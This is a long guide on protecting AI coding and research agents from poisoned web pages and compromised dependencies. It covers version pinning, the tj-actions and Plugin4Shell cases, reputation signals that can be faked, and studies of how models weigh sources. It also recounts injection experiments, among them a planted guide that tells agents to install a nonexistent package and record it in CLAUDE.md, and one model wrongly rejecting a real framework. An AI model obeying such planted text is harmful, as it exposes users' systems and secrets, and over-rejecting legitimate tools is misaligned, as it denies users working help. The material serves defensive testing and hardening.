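Classmethod's *Securely Pinning Action Versions in GitHub Actions* explains that a repository's owner can now make its releases immutable, which stops anyone from moving their tags. Users who rely on a tag have to check whether the owner has turned this on, but pinning to a hash works either way.

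### Pinning each kind of reference

Projects usually pin packages with a lockfile, which lists the exact version and hash of every package they use, including the ones that other packages require. npm, Go and Python's pip all have some form of lockfile. Molecule AI recommends installing with "npm ci", which follows the lockfile strictly, instead of "npm install", which can change it. An agent may use the two commands interchangeably, so the operator should let it run "npm ci" freely but require approval for "npm install".

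A JavaScript project's lockfile can list hundreds of packages. It pins most of them to versions that nobody on the project has reviewed, so the minimum age from the previous section is still useful.

For code in a repository, the project records the full commit identifier. Lullabot's *Always pin GitHub Actions to a commit hash* (2026) requires this for GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated tasks, such as tests, when developers change their code. Each reusable step is called an action, and outsiders write many of them. Lullabot also asks its developers to put the readable version number in a comment beside the identifier. The comment can be wrong without causing an error, so a reviewer should look up the identifier itself and check that it comes from the original repository and not from a fork, which is someone else's copy. GitHub (2025) lets administrators enforce pinning across an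 organisation by making any task that uses an unpinned action fail.

Wikipedia gives each revision of an article a permanent address. An agent that opens this address gets the article text from that revision but the current versions of templates and images, so parts of the page can still change. The operator should save the resulting text and its hash as well as the address. Reddit has no public equivalent, so a saved copy is the only way to pin a thread.

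Vendors often publish only their current documentation, so the operator can keep a copy alongside the code, where the project's history will show every change and who approved it. The copy should match the pinned version of the library, because instructions for version 9 can mislead an agent working with version 8.

Documentation servers are the hardest to pin. Red Hat (2026) points out that the owner of an MCP server can change what it returns without a commit or a review. The replies can still change if the operator pins the server's address or the version of the program that connects to it. Asking for the documentation of one library version narrows the text but doesn't keep it constant, since the server may extract the text again or add new rules from the library's maintainers. The operator can save a reply, review it and have the agent read the file, but then loses the automatic updates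 that made the server attractive. For the shop, this would be worth doing because the documentation server was first on the owner's list.

### How pins performed in the tj-actions compromise

The strongest public evidence for pinning comes from an attack on tj-actions/changed-files, a GitHub action that detects which files have changed. More than 23,000 repositories used it (Sharma, 2025, *Harden-Runner detection*). On 14 March 2025 an attacker added a malicious commit, and all 361 of the action's version tags ended up pointing to it (Esler, 2025, *tj-action/changed-files GitHub action was compromised*). As a result, projects that had used the same version tag for years received new code.

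The code printed passwords and access keys in the log of each task, which anyone can read if the repository is public. StepSecurity, Sharma's company, noticed the attack when its monitoring software recorded a connection to an unexpected address. CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists version 46.0.1 as the fix in its alert *Supply Chain Compromise of Third-Party tj-actions/changed-files* (2025) and tells users to replace any exposed keys immediately.

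Projects that had pinned the action to a full commit identifier kept running the old code, and the security company OX says they were unaffected unless they updated. But when GitGuardian, which sells software for finding leaked keys, examined about 85,000 code changes from the previous six months that mentioned the action, it found that only 30% used a pinned commit.

The damage was much smaller than the figure of 23,000 suggests. Daily Security Review's *GitHub Supply Chain Attack Exposes Secrets in 218 Repositories* reports that the security company Endor Labs found 5,416 repositories referring to the action. Of these, 614 ran it during the attack and 218 leaked secrets. Most of the secrets were access tokens that expired within a day.

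Endor Labs said that some of the other 396 repositories had pinned the commit, while others ran the action before the attacker had moved all the tags. It gave no count for either group, so the case shows that pinning worked but not how many leaks it prevented. SC Media goes further than Endor Labs did, reporting that good practice protected all the repositories that escaped.

### An approval that outlived what the user had approved

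A pin protects only the content it is attached to. In Cursor, a project can include a file that lists MCP servers and the command that starts each one. Cursor asked the user to approve an entry the first time, but versions up to 1.2.4 did not ask again if somebody later changed the command. Anyone who could edit a shared project could therefore get a harmless entry approved and then replace it with a malicious one.

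The security company Check Point reported this flaw in July 2025 and named it MCPoison (CVE-2025-54136). Cursor fixed it the same month in version 1.3, which asks for approval again whenever an entry changes. Earlier versions had in effect tied approval to the entry's name. If Cursor had stored a hash of the approved entry and checked it before each start, the replacement would not have run.

An operator can test other tools for the same weakness by approving a harmless setting, making a harmless change to it, and seeing whether the tool asks for approval again.

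### Plugin4Shell

Coding agents also install plugins, add-ons that can contain instructions, programs and connections to MCP servers. A plugin usually has the same access to the machine as the agent. Users find plugins through marketplaces, catalogues that list where each plugin's code is stored. A marketplace can pin a plugin to one commit to stop the plugin's owner from changing the code after a review.

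*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, reports that Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Google's Gemini CLI did not enforce these pins. All four requested the pinned commit but skipped the fourth of the five steps above, never confirming that the files they received matched that commit. Someone who controlled the plugin's repository could supply different code, and the agent would still report a clean installation of the pinned version. The attack needed no click from the user and could work through an honest marketplace.

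The repair is short. As Constantin (2026), in *Plugin4Shell*, describes it, the agent needs one more line of code that looks up which commit it has actually installed and stops if that isn't the pinned one. The four companies responded differently:

- Anthropic fixed Claude Code in version 2.1.179, released on 16 June.
- OpenAI fixed Codex in version 0.146.0, and AIR verified the fix on 12 August.
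- AIR reported no fix for GitHub Copilot.
- Google told AIR on 4 August that it would not fix Gemini CLI, because it is retiring the product.

Digital Matters' *Plugin4Shell* (2026) compared these claims with the vendors' pages on 27 September and found no sign of a Copilot fix. It also found that the flaw had no CVE number and that none of the nine release notes for Claude Code 2.1.179 mentioned it. An operator who relies only on release notes or vulnerability databases to decide when to update would have missed the flaw.

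AIR calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability in the agent ecosystem. That claim is doubtful because ContextCrush also reached agents through a trusted supplier, and Upstash had fixed it almost seven months earlier. AIR sells its own plugin marketplace, which may explain some of its emphasis, but the two fixes support its technical finding.

Companies that still use an unfixed agent can reduce the risk. GitHub (2026) lets enterprises restrict Copilot to plugins from marketplaces they name. This leaves fewer repositories to trust, but one of them could still turn malicious. Copying the reviewed plugin into a repository the company controls is safer, because an attacker who can't change that repository can't exploit the flaw.

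### Reviewing an update before moving the pin

When a pinned page changes, the operator's software should save the new version, keep it from the agent and show the reviewer what changed. The reviewer should first check anything the agent might act on, including commands, links, permissions and recommended settings. New package and domain names need the ownership checks from the earlier section. If nearly every line differs, the reviewer should treat the page as new.

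The reviewer should also ask why the text changed. A new install command is easier to accept if the vendor also announced the package somewhere else, ideally on a site that someone with a stolen password for the first page could not edit. For a package, the reviewer should compare the files that the registry delivers, not just the public repository, because an attacker with the publisher's login can upload code that never appears in the repository. A publisher's signature can help link the delivered files to the repository.

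GitHub advises open-source maintainers to let only the project's own people or Dependabot, its automatic update tool, change pins, and to be suspicious when an outsider proposes such a change. It makes sense to treat the agent as an outsider too. It can propose a new version and summarise the differences, but a person should check the summary against the new text, since that text may have influenced the agent.

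Once the reviewer approves the update, the software replaces the file and the hash together. The old copy should stay available so that the operator can restore it if somebody later finds a problem.

### What a pin cannot fix

Pinning to a version that is already malicious keeps the malicious code in use. The security company Cycode counted projects pinned to the malicious tj-actions commit as vulnerable. People are most likely to pin a malicious version just after an attack, when they follow advice to start pinning and copy the identifier that a tag currently points to. In May 2026 an attacker moved all the tags of another action, actions-cool/issues-helper. Robert, who blogs about software operations, told users to take an identifier from the main branch's history before 18 May, and never from a tag.

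A pinned page can also send the agent to something unpinned. The shop's saved installation page may contain a command that installs the newest version of a package, or a link to a live page. The lockfile has to cover the package, and the software around the agent has to control whether the agent follows the link.

Actions have the same problem, because one action can use another. SecurityWeek's *Impact, Root Cause of GitHub Actions Supply Chain Hack Revealed* reports that the compromised tj-actions action used a second one from the same maintainers, which used reviewdog/action-setup. The security company Wiz believes that an attack on reviewdog/action-setup probably gave the attacker access to tj-actions. According to CISA, that earlier compromise lasted less than two hours on 11 March. More than 3,000 other actions used reviewdog/action-setup directly. A project that pinned one of them by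 commit could still have received the bad code if that action referred to reviewdog/action-setup by tag.

GitHub (2026) acknowledges that commit identifiers are hard to manage at scale and leave these indirect dependencies opaque. In March 2026 it announced a lockfile for GitHub Actions that would record the commit of every action, direct or indirect. Wang notes in *GitHub Actions Workflow Lockfiles Are Coming* that package managers have had lockfiles for years.

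Old pins also delay security fixes, as holding periods do. With a monthly review, a correction to a pinned page waits about two weeks on average and a month at worst. The operator should subscribe to security notices for everything on the list and review an affected item as soon as a notice arrives. These notices may also reveal that a pinned version is malicious, which the hash check cannot detect.

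### Forty pages and a monthly review

Suppose the shop's owner has pinned 40 pages for the coding agent and the research agent, and reviews them once a month. If the owner reread every page in full at 15 minutes each, the review would take 10 hours. Software that compares the saved text with the live text can skip unchanged pages, so the time depends on how many pages change:

> monthly reviewing time = number of changed pages × minutes per changed page, added up over all groups

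The numbers in this table are invented. They are based on the assumptions that the comparison ignores adverts and layout, that the owner already knows the subject, and that installation pages take longer to review than other pages of the same length because the owner has to check every name and command.

| Pages | Number pinned | Changed in a typical month | Minutes per changed page | Minutes per month | What the agent can do after reading |
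|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment company's installation and security pages | 6 | 2 | 20 | 40 | Edit code and run commands |
| Payment company's reference pages | 14 | 4 | 15 | 60 | Edit code and run commands |
| Guides to other libraries | 8 | 2 | 15 | 30 | Edit code and run commands |
| Old forum threads about error messages | 4 | 1 | 10 | 10 | Edit code and run commands |
| Industry news and price lists | 5 | 5 | 20 | 100 | Write a report |
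| Wikipedia articles | 3 | 3 | 20 | 60 | Write a report |
| Total | 40 | 17 | | 300 | |

The review takes 5 hours. The owner should stop pinning the news pages and price lists first. They take up a third of that time, the research agent can only write reports, and a month-old price list will make those reports wrong even without an attack. The Wikipedia articles should be next. Dropping both groups removes 8 of the 40 pages and cuts the review to 2 hours and 20 minutes. If the reports guide expensive decisions, the owner might instead keep the Wikipedia articles pinned and review them every three months.

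For the forum threads, the owner can keep the saved copies and stop updating them, which saves 10 minutes. Going back to the live threads would save the same time, but anyone can add a comment there, and the coding agent would read it. The threads matter little to the shop, and an old answer about an old error message seldom improves. If an answer stops working, the owner can delete the copy.

Some months will take much longer than the table suggests. If the payment company rewrites its documentation for a major release, all 20 of its pages may change at once. Those pages alone would take 330 minutes to review instead of 100. The owner could put off the reference pages until the shop moves to the new release, because the old copies still describe the version it uses. The owner should still review the six installation and security pages right away, since they are the most likely to contain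 an urgent correction or a new command.

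## Using reputation to decide which pages to trust

Few operators can review everything an agent reads. Even after pinning 40 pages, the shop's owner will keep finding new ones in the agents' logs, and will usually have to judge those by reputation signals. These include who is behind a page or package, its history, and how many people seem to use it. Some of these signals are much harder to fake than others.

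### Identity

Control of a domain is the easiest kind of identity to check. When an agent opens a page over an encrypted connection, the site's certificate shows that whoever runs the server controls the domain name. An attacker can get an equally valid certificate for a lookalike domain, which usually costs a few euros a year to register. The certificate therefore helps only if the operator already knows the right domain.

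Some marketplaces verify publishers by having them prove they control a company's domain or code repository. To fake this, an attacker would have to take over the domain, the repository or the publisher's account. But verification doesn't show that a publisher is honest. Before Upstash fixed the ContextCrush flaw, an attacker could register a malicious library on Context7 as its genuine maintainer.

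A build attestation connects a package to its source code. The service that builds the package signs a statement naming the repository and commit it used, and anyone can check the signature. Both npm and PyPI support these attestations. An attacker who steals a publisher's password and uploads a package from another computer can't produce a valid statement that names the publisher's repository. If earlier releases had an attestation and the newest one doesn't, the operator should find out why before the agent installs it.

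Forging an attestation would require control of the vendor's repository or the build service. However, an attacker who changes the repository will get a valid attestation for malicious code, and so will anyone who publishes malware from their own repository. The operator therefore has to check both that the signature is valid and which repository the attestation names.

### History

Attackers can buy an old domain, as happened with polyfill.io, or register a new one and wait for it to age. They can also fake a software project's history with almost no effort. Swierzy, Pohl and colleagues (2025) point out in *How Reliable Are FOSS Popularity Metrics?* that code-hosting sites display commit data exactly as the maintainer supplies it. A project that began yesterday can therefore appear to have years of steady work behind it. Signed commits don't help, because a malicious maintainer can sign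 them too. Release dates recorded by a package registry are better evidence, because the publisher doesn't set them.

Past incidents are harder to hide because security companies and vulnerability databases keep their own records. But a clean record may only mean that nobody has looked closely, and a known incident isn't always a reason to reject a source. For example, Upstash fixed ContextCrush within a week of the report, and an operator can learn more about the company from that fix than from an empty record.

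### Popularity

A researcher at Noma Labs used self-generated traffic to get a "trending" badge and a "top 4%" ranking on Context7. Context7 also gives libraries trust scores, but faking a score is no harder than faking the signals used to calculate it.

GitHub users give stars to projects they like or want to find again, but stars can also be bought. Swierzy and colleagues cite a report in which the cheapest cost €0.08 each, though GitHub detected and removed those within a month. Stars from more convincing accounts cost €0.80.

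*Six Million (Suspected) Fake Stars on GitHub* (He, Kapravelos and colleagues, 2024) estimated how common fake stars are by searching GitHub's public records for accounts that starred one project and then did almost nothing else, and for groups of accounts that repeatedly starred the same projects at about the same time. It found 6.0 million suspected fake stars from July 2019 to December 2024, and 18,617 projects that had apparently run a campaign to get them. At the peak in July 2024, about one in six of the projects that gained at least 50 stars that month were involved in such campaigns.

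Most of these projects would never have reached a coding agent through a package registry. Only 229 had links from published packages, and many of the rest seem to have been malware disguised as pirated software, game cheats or cryptocurrency bots. They also tended to disappear quickly, so a short waiting period would have exposed many of them. By January 2025, 90% were gone from GitHub, compared with 5% of a random sample of projects with at least 50 stars.

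Download counts are even easier to inflate, because a program can download the same package repeatedly. Swierzy and colleagues found no sign that npm limits how many downloads it counts from one visitor. *SpellBound* (2020) found that most packages on npm and PyPI had fewer than 350 downloads a week, so a few hundred automated downloads a week could make an unused package look more popular than most.

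Someone can also make a package look important by creating other packages whose only purpose is to list it as a requirement. Swierzy and colleagues identified 71,710 npm packages that belonged to such schemes, about 2% of the registry. The motive was apparently to collect payments from a programme that rewarded widely used projects. Of the 1,000 packages that were directly required by the most other packages, 532 were part of the scheme. When the researchers also counted indirect requirements, none of the top 1,000 were.

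Search rank is more expensive to influence. Zhang and colleagues, who studied the poisoning of research agents, cite an estimate that the search optimisation industry is worth more than $80 billion a year. But an attacker who edits a page that already ranks well gets its position without paying for it.

Popularity figures can mislead even when nobody has faked them. *ADK Arena* (2026) compared software kits for building agents and found that MetaGPT had 67,500 stars but only 42,000 downloads a month. Anthropic's kit had 3,300 stars and 103.8 million downloads a month, because other packages install it automatically. An operator who required 10,000 stars would have accepted MetaGPT and rejected Anthropic's kit, which many products depend on.

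Faking popularity does not always attract users. Shen and Sood (2026), in *Social Proof is in the Pudding*, bought stars for a random selection of new Python packages and asked people they knew to add more. In a second experiment, they used a script to raise the median download count from about 20 to 100. Three months later, neither group had noticeably more downloads than similar packages the researchers had left alone. But the artificial increases were small, and the experiments could not have detected a single company adopting a malicious package. The experiments also measured downloads by people's ordinary tools, so they don't show how an agent that compares star counts would behave.

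| Signal | What it shows | What faking it takes |
|---|---|---|
| Domain certificate | Whoever runs the server controls the domain | A lookalike domain, for a few euros a year |
| Verified publisher | The publisher controls a company's domain or repository | Taking over the domain, repository or account |
| Build attestation | The repository and commit a package came from | Control of the repository or the build service |
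| Age of a domain | When somebody first registered the name | Buying an old domain, or waiting |
| Commit history | What the maintainer says happened | Almost nothing |
| Release dates in a registry | When each version appeared | Waiting |
| Stars | How many accounts marked the project | €0.08 to €0.80 each |
| Downloads and "trending" badges | How much traffic the package received | Automated traffic |
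| Search rank | How prominently a search engine lists the page | Paid optimisation, or editing a page that already ranks well |

### How models weigh sources

Agents also judge sources themselves, and an early test suggested that they trusted popular sites too readily. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks*, put posts on Reddit that directed shopping agents to a fake shop. In all 10 trials, the agents that followed the posts gave the shop the credit card details the researchers had supplied. When the researchers gave the agents the shop's address directly, the attack failed all 10 times.

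Li and colleagues, mostly at Columbia University, concluded that the attack depended on the agents' trust in established platforms. That is plausible, but the Reddit post also told the agent to visit the shop, so the comparison doesn't separate the effect of Reddit's name from that of the instruction. *Phishing for Agents*, a summary of the study, says that both agents tested failed every time and that both sent phishing emails from the user's account in all 10 trials. But the paper says that one of them, MultiOn, had gone out of service before the researchers began recording success rates, so the figures seem to describe only Anthropic's Computer Use, an early web agent.

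Newer models still choose partly by source. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on searches for products, hotels and academic papers. When results from different websites met the user's requirements equally well, every model favoured some websites and avoided others. In other pairs, one result met one requirement fewer. The models picked this worse result a median of 68% of the time when it came from a preferred site and the better one came from a site the model tended to avoid. When the sites were swapped, they picked the worse result 2% of the time. Changing only the source label on a result also changed how often the models selected it.

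The models in that study largely preferred the same sites, and *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?* (2026) also found that source preferences were strongly correlated across models. An attacker who gets text onto a widely preferred site may therefore influence many different agents.

In *Whose Facts Win?*, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) gave 13 older open-weight models pairs of contradictory facts from invented sources. The models generally preferred government sources to newspapers, and newspapers to individuals. They also favoured newspapers with a higher circulation and social media accounts with more followers, though people can buy followers. Repeating a claim from a less credible source could reverse the preference.

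Chen, Ren and colleagues (2026) tested fake reputation more directly in *How Much Can We Trust LLM Search Agents?*. They inserted invented pages into search results for 44 questions about health, finance, law and consumer technology, and counted how often 13 models recommended the product those pages promoted. The success rate ranged from 0.0% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 to 31.4% for Gemini 3 Flash. A single page that imitated an institution succeeded in 14.2% of cases on average, compared with 37.2% for a fake institution backed by a review and a forum post that cited it.

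Gemini 3 Flash was much more likely to accept a claim when several apparently separate sources agreed. The attack succeeded in 39% of cases with one source, 55% with two and 77% with three. Repeating the same source made little difference. Repetition had a larger effect in experiments by Schuster and colleagues, who tested older models and usually required them to choose one of two answers. The position of the fake pages in the search results had no significant effect on Gemini 3 Flash.

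Chen and colleagues also asked three models to recommend skills, which are instruction files for agents. When three fake sources recommended a skill that didn't exist, GPT-5.4-mini accepted it in 17 of 18 cases and GPT-5.5 in 16. Claude Sonnet 4.6 never accepted it, but in 8 of 10 cases without an attack, it wrongly rejected OpenClaw, a real agent framework, or its skills. Distrusting everything unfamiliar protects an agent from this attack but makes it less useful.

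Recognising a reliable source and relying on it are different abilities. In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) showed models two contradictory reports and a record of how often each source had been right. They then swapped the records and measured how far the models' choices moved towards the source that now had the better record.

| Model | Identified the source with the better record | Change in choices after the swap |
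|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Sol | 100.0% | 100.0 percentage points |
| Kimi K2.6 | 100.0% | 88.3 points |
| Grok 4.3 | 100.0% | 73.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 98.8% | 33.0 points |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 6.3 points |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 99.5% | 0.0 points |

A model can score low in the last column without being gullible. GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.7 gave more weight to whether reports rested on independent evidence, which is also sensible. But an operator can't predict how an agent will use a source's record by asking it which source is more reliable, since all six models answer that question almost perfectly.

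Professional-looking text can also substitute for a good reputation. In *Trust, but Don't Verify*, Pradhan and Goley (2026) gave six models four conflicting estimates, one of which came with impossible statistics, such as a margin of error of about 0.03 percentage points for a study of 2,400 people. The models usually spotted that error when they examined the claim alone. When they weighed the claim against the other three, the impossible statistics increased its influence by about 74% as much as valid statistics did. Telling the models exactly which errors to look for made some of them more sceptical, but of valid statistics as well.

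The operator's own software should decide which sources to allow, because its rules stay the same when the operator changes models or a page looks convincing.

### When the good name is real

Most of these tests use false or unknown sources, whereas a watering-hole attack uses a real one. The Polish regulator's website still had its government address, long history and readership of banks while it was delivering the attackers' script. The attackers didn't need to fake a reputation, and the site would have passed a domain check throughout the attack.

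Chen and colleagues assumed that the attacker doesn't control real high-authority sites, such as government websites or Wikipedia. Claude Sonnet 4.6's perfect result therefore shows that it resisted fake authorities, but it might still accept false text on a real one. A model that relies heavily on a source's record, as GPT-6 Sol did, should be better than most at resisting an unfamiliar source with a poor record. It may also be easier to mislead once an attacker takes over a source with an excellent record.

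Domain reputation also treats everyone who writes on a site alike. Millions of Reddit members share one reputation, and on GitHub the payment company's repository shares one with a repository that an attacker created this morning. For shared sites, the operator should judge the account, repository or subreddit instead. That doesn't help if an attacker has taken over the payment company's account. Only checking the text itself, for example by comparing it with an earlier copy, can then reveal the change.

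### Allow-lists

An allow-list specifies the only sites an agent may contact. It leaves attackers fewer places to plant text, and anyone responsible for the agent can read the whole list in a few minutes. It is also enforced outside the model, so text on a page can't cause the agent to contact a site that isn't listed.

Willison's *Codex agent internet access* describes the allow-list that OpenAI added to the cloud version of its coding agent in June 2025. Internet access was off by default. Users who turned it on could choose the sites themselves or start from a ready-made list of 71 domains commonly needed to install packages. Willison warned that any of the 71 might provide a way to send data out, and OpenAI advised users to allow only the domains they needed. Users could also limit the agent to requests that fetch pages, which blocks ordinary uploads.

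OpenAI argues in *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026) that lists of trusted sites are not enough, for two main reasons. Many legitimate sites have redirects, which forward visitors to another address, so a link that starts on an approved domain can end on an attacker's. People also use many sites beyond the well-known ones, so a strict list produces frequent warnings, and users learn to click through them without thinking.

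The operator can fix the redirect problem by checking every address in the chain, including the last. The objection about warnings is harder to answer, and how serious it is depends on the agent's work. The shop's coding agent may need only the payment company's documentation, npm and a few library sites, so refusals would be rare enough for someone to investigate each one. A research agent that compares products could hit an unlisted site in almost every task. It would need a much longer list, or permission to read widely but no access to secrets or a command line.

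### Checking whether an address is already public

OpenAI's alternative is to check the exact address instead of the site's reputation. An agent can leak a secret by opening an address that contains it (see the section on caching). An address containing the shop's payment key would be new, because nobody else would have had a reason to publish it.

OpenAI maintains an index of public addresses, collected by a web crawler that has no access to users' conversations or accounts. Before the agent opens a page automatically, the software checks whether that exact address is in the index. If it isn't, the software either has the agent try another site or shows the user a warning. Some warnings remain, but an ordinary page on an unfamiliar site no longer triggers one if the crawler has already found it.

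This check guards against data leaks, but OpenAI says that a page that passes may still be untrustworthy, misleading or full of harmful instructions. A poisoned documentation page will normally pass, because its address was public long before the attacker changed the text. Operators can combine the check with an allow-list, which limits where the agent reads, but neither measure examines the page's content.

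### Blocking pages that anyone can edit

An operator can also block sites where strangers can write. Zhang and colleagues tested this on Co-STORM, one of the research agents in their study, by removing the eight platforms they had classed as user-generated from its search results. They ran all 176 questions with and without the block.

| Average per question | All sources | User-generated sources blocked |
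|---|---|---|
| Pages retrieved | 12.5 | 10.2 |
| Citations in the report | 14.9 | 12.9 |
| Length of the report | 547 words | 514 words |
| Quality score, from 1 to 5 | 4.30 | 4.26 |
| Diversity of sources, from 0 to 1 | 0.604 | 0.585 |

Blocking hardly changed the quality score, but the researchers think the scores understate what was lost. A language model graded the reports for coverage, novelty, relevance and depth, and its grades mainly reflected how well Co-STORM's own model could write up whatever sources it had. The diversity score compared the meaning of the sources, but didn't fully capture what makes forum posts distinctive, such as informal language and first-person experience. A report on cancelling broadband could therefore lose the account of someone who had done it and still get nearly the same score.

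Co-STORM didn't search for pages to replace the blocked ones, so each report used about 18% fewer pages. Other agents might lose more, particularly OmniThink, which retrieves only about six pages per question. The block also misses smaller forums that aren't on the list and companies' own websites that an attacker has changed.

Blocking user-generated pages is still a good choice for the shop's coding agent, because an occasional useful forum answer doesn't justify giving strangers a way to run commands through the agent. For the research agent, it makes more sense to label these pages and require a second, independent source for anything important that comes from them.

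### A rule for combining the signals

The operator should let the agent use a source only after identifying who controls the page or package and finding a reason to trust that party for the task. For the payment library, a good reason would be a build attestation that names the payment company's repository, together with a link to that repository from the company's main website. Swierzy and colleagues suggest starting from projects that somebody has already confirmed as genuine and following their references to others, which would help with smaller libraries. A Reddit thread fails this test for the coding agent because the operator knows who runs Reddit but not who wrote the advice.

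The source's history then determines how closely to review it. If the same owner has run the documentation for years and handled past incidents well, the agent can read a cached copy after a short holding period. If the source is new or has recently changed owners, or if its owner has hidden an incident, a person should approve each change before the agent sees it. A source that changes owners should also go through the identity check again, however good its record was under the previous owner.

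Popularity should never be enough to admit a source or to relax the review. It can still help the operator spot something odd, such as a package that thousands of others supposedly depend on but hardly anyone downloads. Low popularity isn't a reason to reject a source either, since a new library from the payment company might have only a dozen stars and still be what the shop needs.

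## Testing an agent against poisoned pages and limiting the damage

Even a careful operator's agent may read a poisoned page, because attackers can take over a trusted source. The operator can test how the agent would respond by poisoning a copy of a page and having the agent read it.

### A safe test

The test should run on an isolated machine that holds no real passwords, access keys or customer records. Software on that machine gives the agent the altered copy instead of the genuine page, as in the tests by Zhang and colleagues, so nobody has to publish the copy on the live web.

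The added text should contain a harmless marker, such as the name of an invented product or package. A unique name is easy to search for and very unlikely to appear in the agent's work by chance. If the marker is a package name, the operator should put an empty package with that name in a registry on the test machine and block the public registries. Without that block, a test can harm outside systems, as the Anthropic test described earlier did.

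For each run, the operator should record separately:

- whether the agent received the altered text
- what the agent did afterwards, including the files it changed, the commands it tried to run and the connections it tried to open
- what the agent told its user, and whether any warning came before or after it acted.

When calculating how often an agent resists poisoned text, the operator should leave out runs in which the agent never received it, because those runs don't test its resistance.

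The agent should have the same model, standing instructions and tools as it does in real work. Results vary, so the operator should repeat each task many times. Some runs should use the unaltered page, to show how often the agent raises a false alarm. Finally, the operator can restore the genuine page and give the agent another task in the same project, to check whether anything from the altered page remains in the project's files or the agent's memory.

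### The Context Hub experiment

The AI researcher Andrew Ng introduced Context Hub, an open-source service that supplies documentation to coding agents. Outside contributors can propose new documents, which the maintainers accept or reject. In *“Stack Overflow for AI Agents” Sounds Great*, Mickey Shmueli (2026) tested what would happen if the maintainers accepted a poisoned document.

In March 2026, Shmueli wrote two poisoned guides, one covering Stripe's checkout page and the other covering Plaid, a service that connects programs to bank accounts. Each guide contained instructions for the agent to install a package that did not exist and record it as a requirement in CLAUDE.md, the file that holds a project's standing instructions for Claude Code. Shmueli served both guides from the test machine through Context Hub's own software and never submitted them to the public service.

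The experiment covered three Claude models of increasing size: Haiku, Sonnet and Opus. Shmueli ran each model ten times with each of the two guides at each of four levels of reasoning effort, for a total of 240 runs. A script restored the project folder before every run and searched for the package's exact name in the files afterwards.

| Model | Added the fake package to the project's code or package list | Added it to CLAUDE.md | Warned the user |
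|---|---|---|---|
| Haiku | 80 of 80 | 71 of 80 | 0 of 80 |
| Sonnet | 35 of 80 | 46 of 80 | 38 of 80 |
| Opus | 0 of 80 | 15 of 80 | 39 of 80 |

Sonnet warned the user in almost half of its runs, but in some of those runs it still added the package. Counting every warning as a success would overstate how well it resisted the attack.

Opus never added the package to the code or the package list, so a test that checked only those files would have passed it every time. But in 15 of its 40 runs with the Stripe guide, it recorded the package in CLAUDE.md as something the project needed. Developers usually share this file with the rest of the project, so their colleagues' agents would read it too. Shmueli describes this spread as proven, but the script reset the folder after each run and no later session read the altered file, so the experiment didn't test whether another agent would follow the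 instruction.

The standing instructions told the agent to consult Context Hub before writing code and to follow the setup steps in the documentation, which probably made all three models more compliant. Many real projects have similar instructions, but an operator whose agent has none might see lower rates. Anthropic has since released newer models.

Shmueli develops LAP, a competing service that generates documentation from companies' official specifications, and says so in the report. Shmueli made the files and transcripts from each run available, so the counts are easy to check. The rivalry is more of a reason for caution about Shmueli's criticism, quoted by SC Media, that Context Hub's process for reviewing submissions "appears to prioritize documentation volume over security review".

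At the time, Context Hub had closed 97 submissions and merged 58 of them, or about 60%. That figure is weak evidence of careless reviewing, since most of the 58 may have been accurate and useful. More worryingly, Shmueli observed that the maintainers merged some documentation within hours, while three proposed security improvements had received no review. Still, nobody knows whether the maintainers would have noticed a poisoned guide, because Shmueli did not send them one.

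### What zero out of 80 can prove

Opus's score of 0 out of 80 doesn't mean that it would never add the fake package. If the true probability in each run is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures in 80 runs is (1 − p)⁸⁰. The usual upper bound is the value of p that makes this chance 5%:

> (1 − p)⁸⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/80) ≈ 0.037, or 3.7%

If the true failure rate were higher than 3.7%, there would be less than a 5% chance of seeing no failures in 80 runs. The result therefore rules out a high failure rate but not a moderate one. At 3.7%, an agent that read the page 1,000 times would add the package about 37 times.

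If there were no failures, dividing 3 by the number of runs gives nearly the same bound. An operator needs 299 clean runs for a bound below 1% and about 3,000 for a bound below 0.1%.

The calculation assumes that the runs are independent, but Opus's 80 runs used only two guides, with the same request each time. If the wording of one guide made the attack less likely to work on Opus, it could have done so in all 40 runs with that guide. The bound therefore applies to those two guides and is weak evidence about any other. An operator would learn more from ten runs on each of 30 pages than from 300 runs on one page.

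### How well current models resist planted instructions

AI companies publish some of their own test results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. The table gives results from Anthropic's cards. VentureBeat reported the figures for Opus 4.6, Digital Applied (2026) reported the coding results for Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, and The Decoder reported the rest. An adaptive attacker changes its approach after each failure. Gray Swan is a security company that tests AI systems.

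| Model | Test | Attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6 | Coding, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 0% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 1 attempt, no added safeguards | 17.8% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, no added safeguards | 78.6% |
| Opus 4.6 | Graphical interface, 200 attempts, with safeguards | 57.1% |
| Opus 4.8 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 2.09% |
| Fable 5 | Coding, adaptive attacker | 0.41% |
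| Opus 4.8 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 5.5% |
| Fable 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.8% |
| Mythos 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.6% |
| Opus 5 | Gray Swan's benchmark, 15 attempts | 2.0% |
| Opus 5 | Web browser, 129 scenarios | 0% |

Resistance improved quickly during 2026. In June, Anthropic reported that its newly released Mythos 5 had the best result so far on Gray Swan's benchmark, and Opus 5 beat it the following month. But a good score in one setting may not carry over to another. Opus 4.6 resisted every attack when coding, while most of the repeated attacks succeeded when it used a graphical interface.

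If attempts on the graphical interface had been independent, each with the same 17.8% chance of success, attackers would almost certainly have succeeded in every scenario by the 200th attempt. They succeeded in 78.6%, so some scenarios must have been much harder than others. No attack on Opus 5 succeeded in the browser test, but the earlier calculation still gives an upper bound of about 2.3% on the attack success rate.

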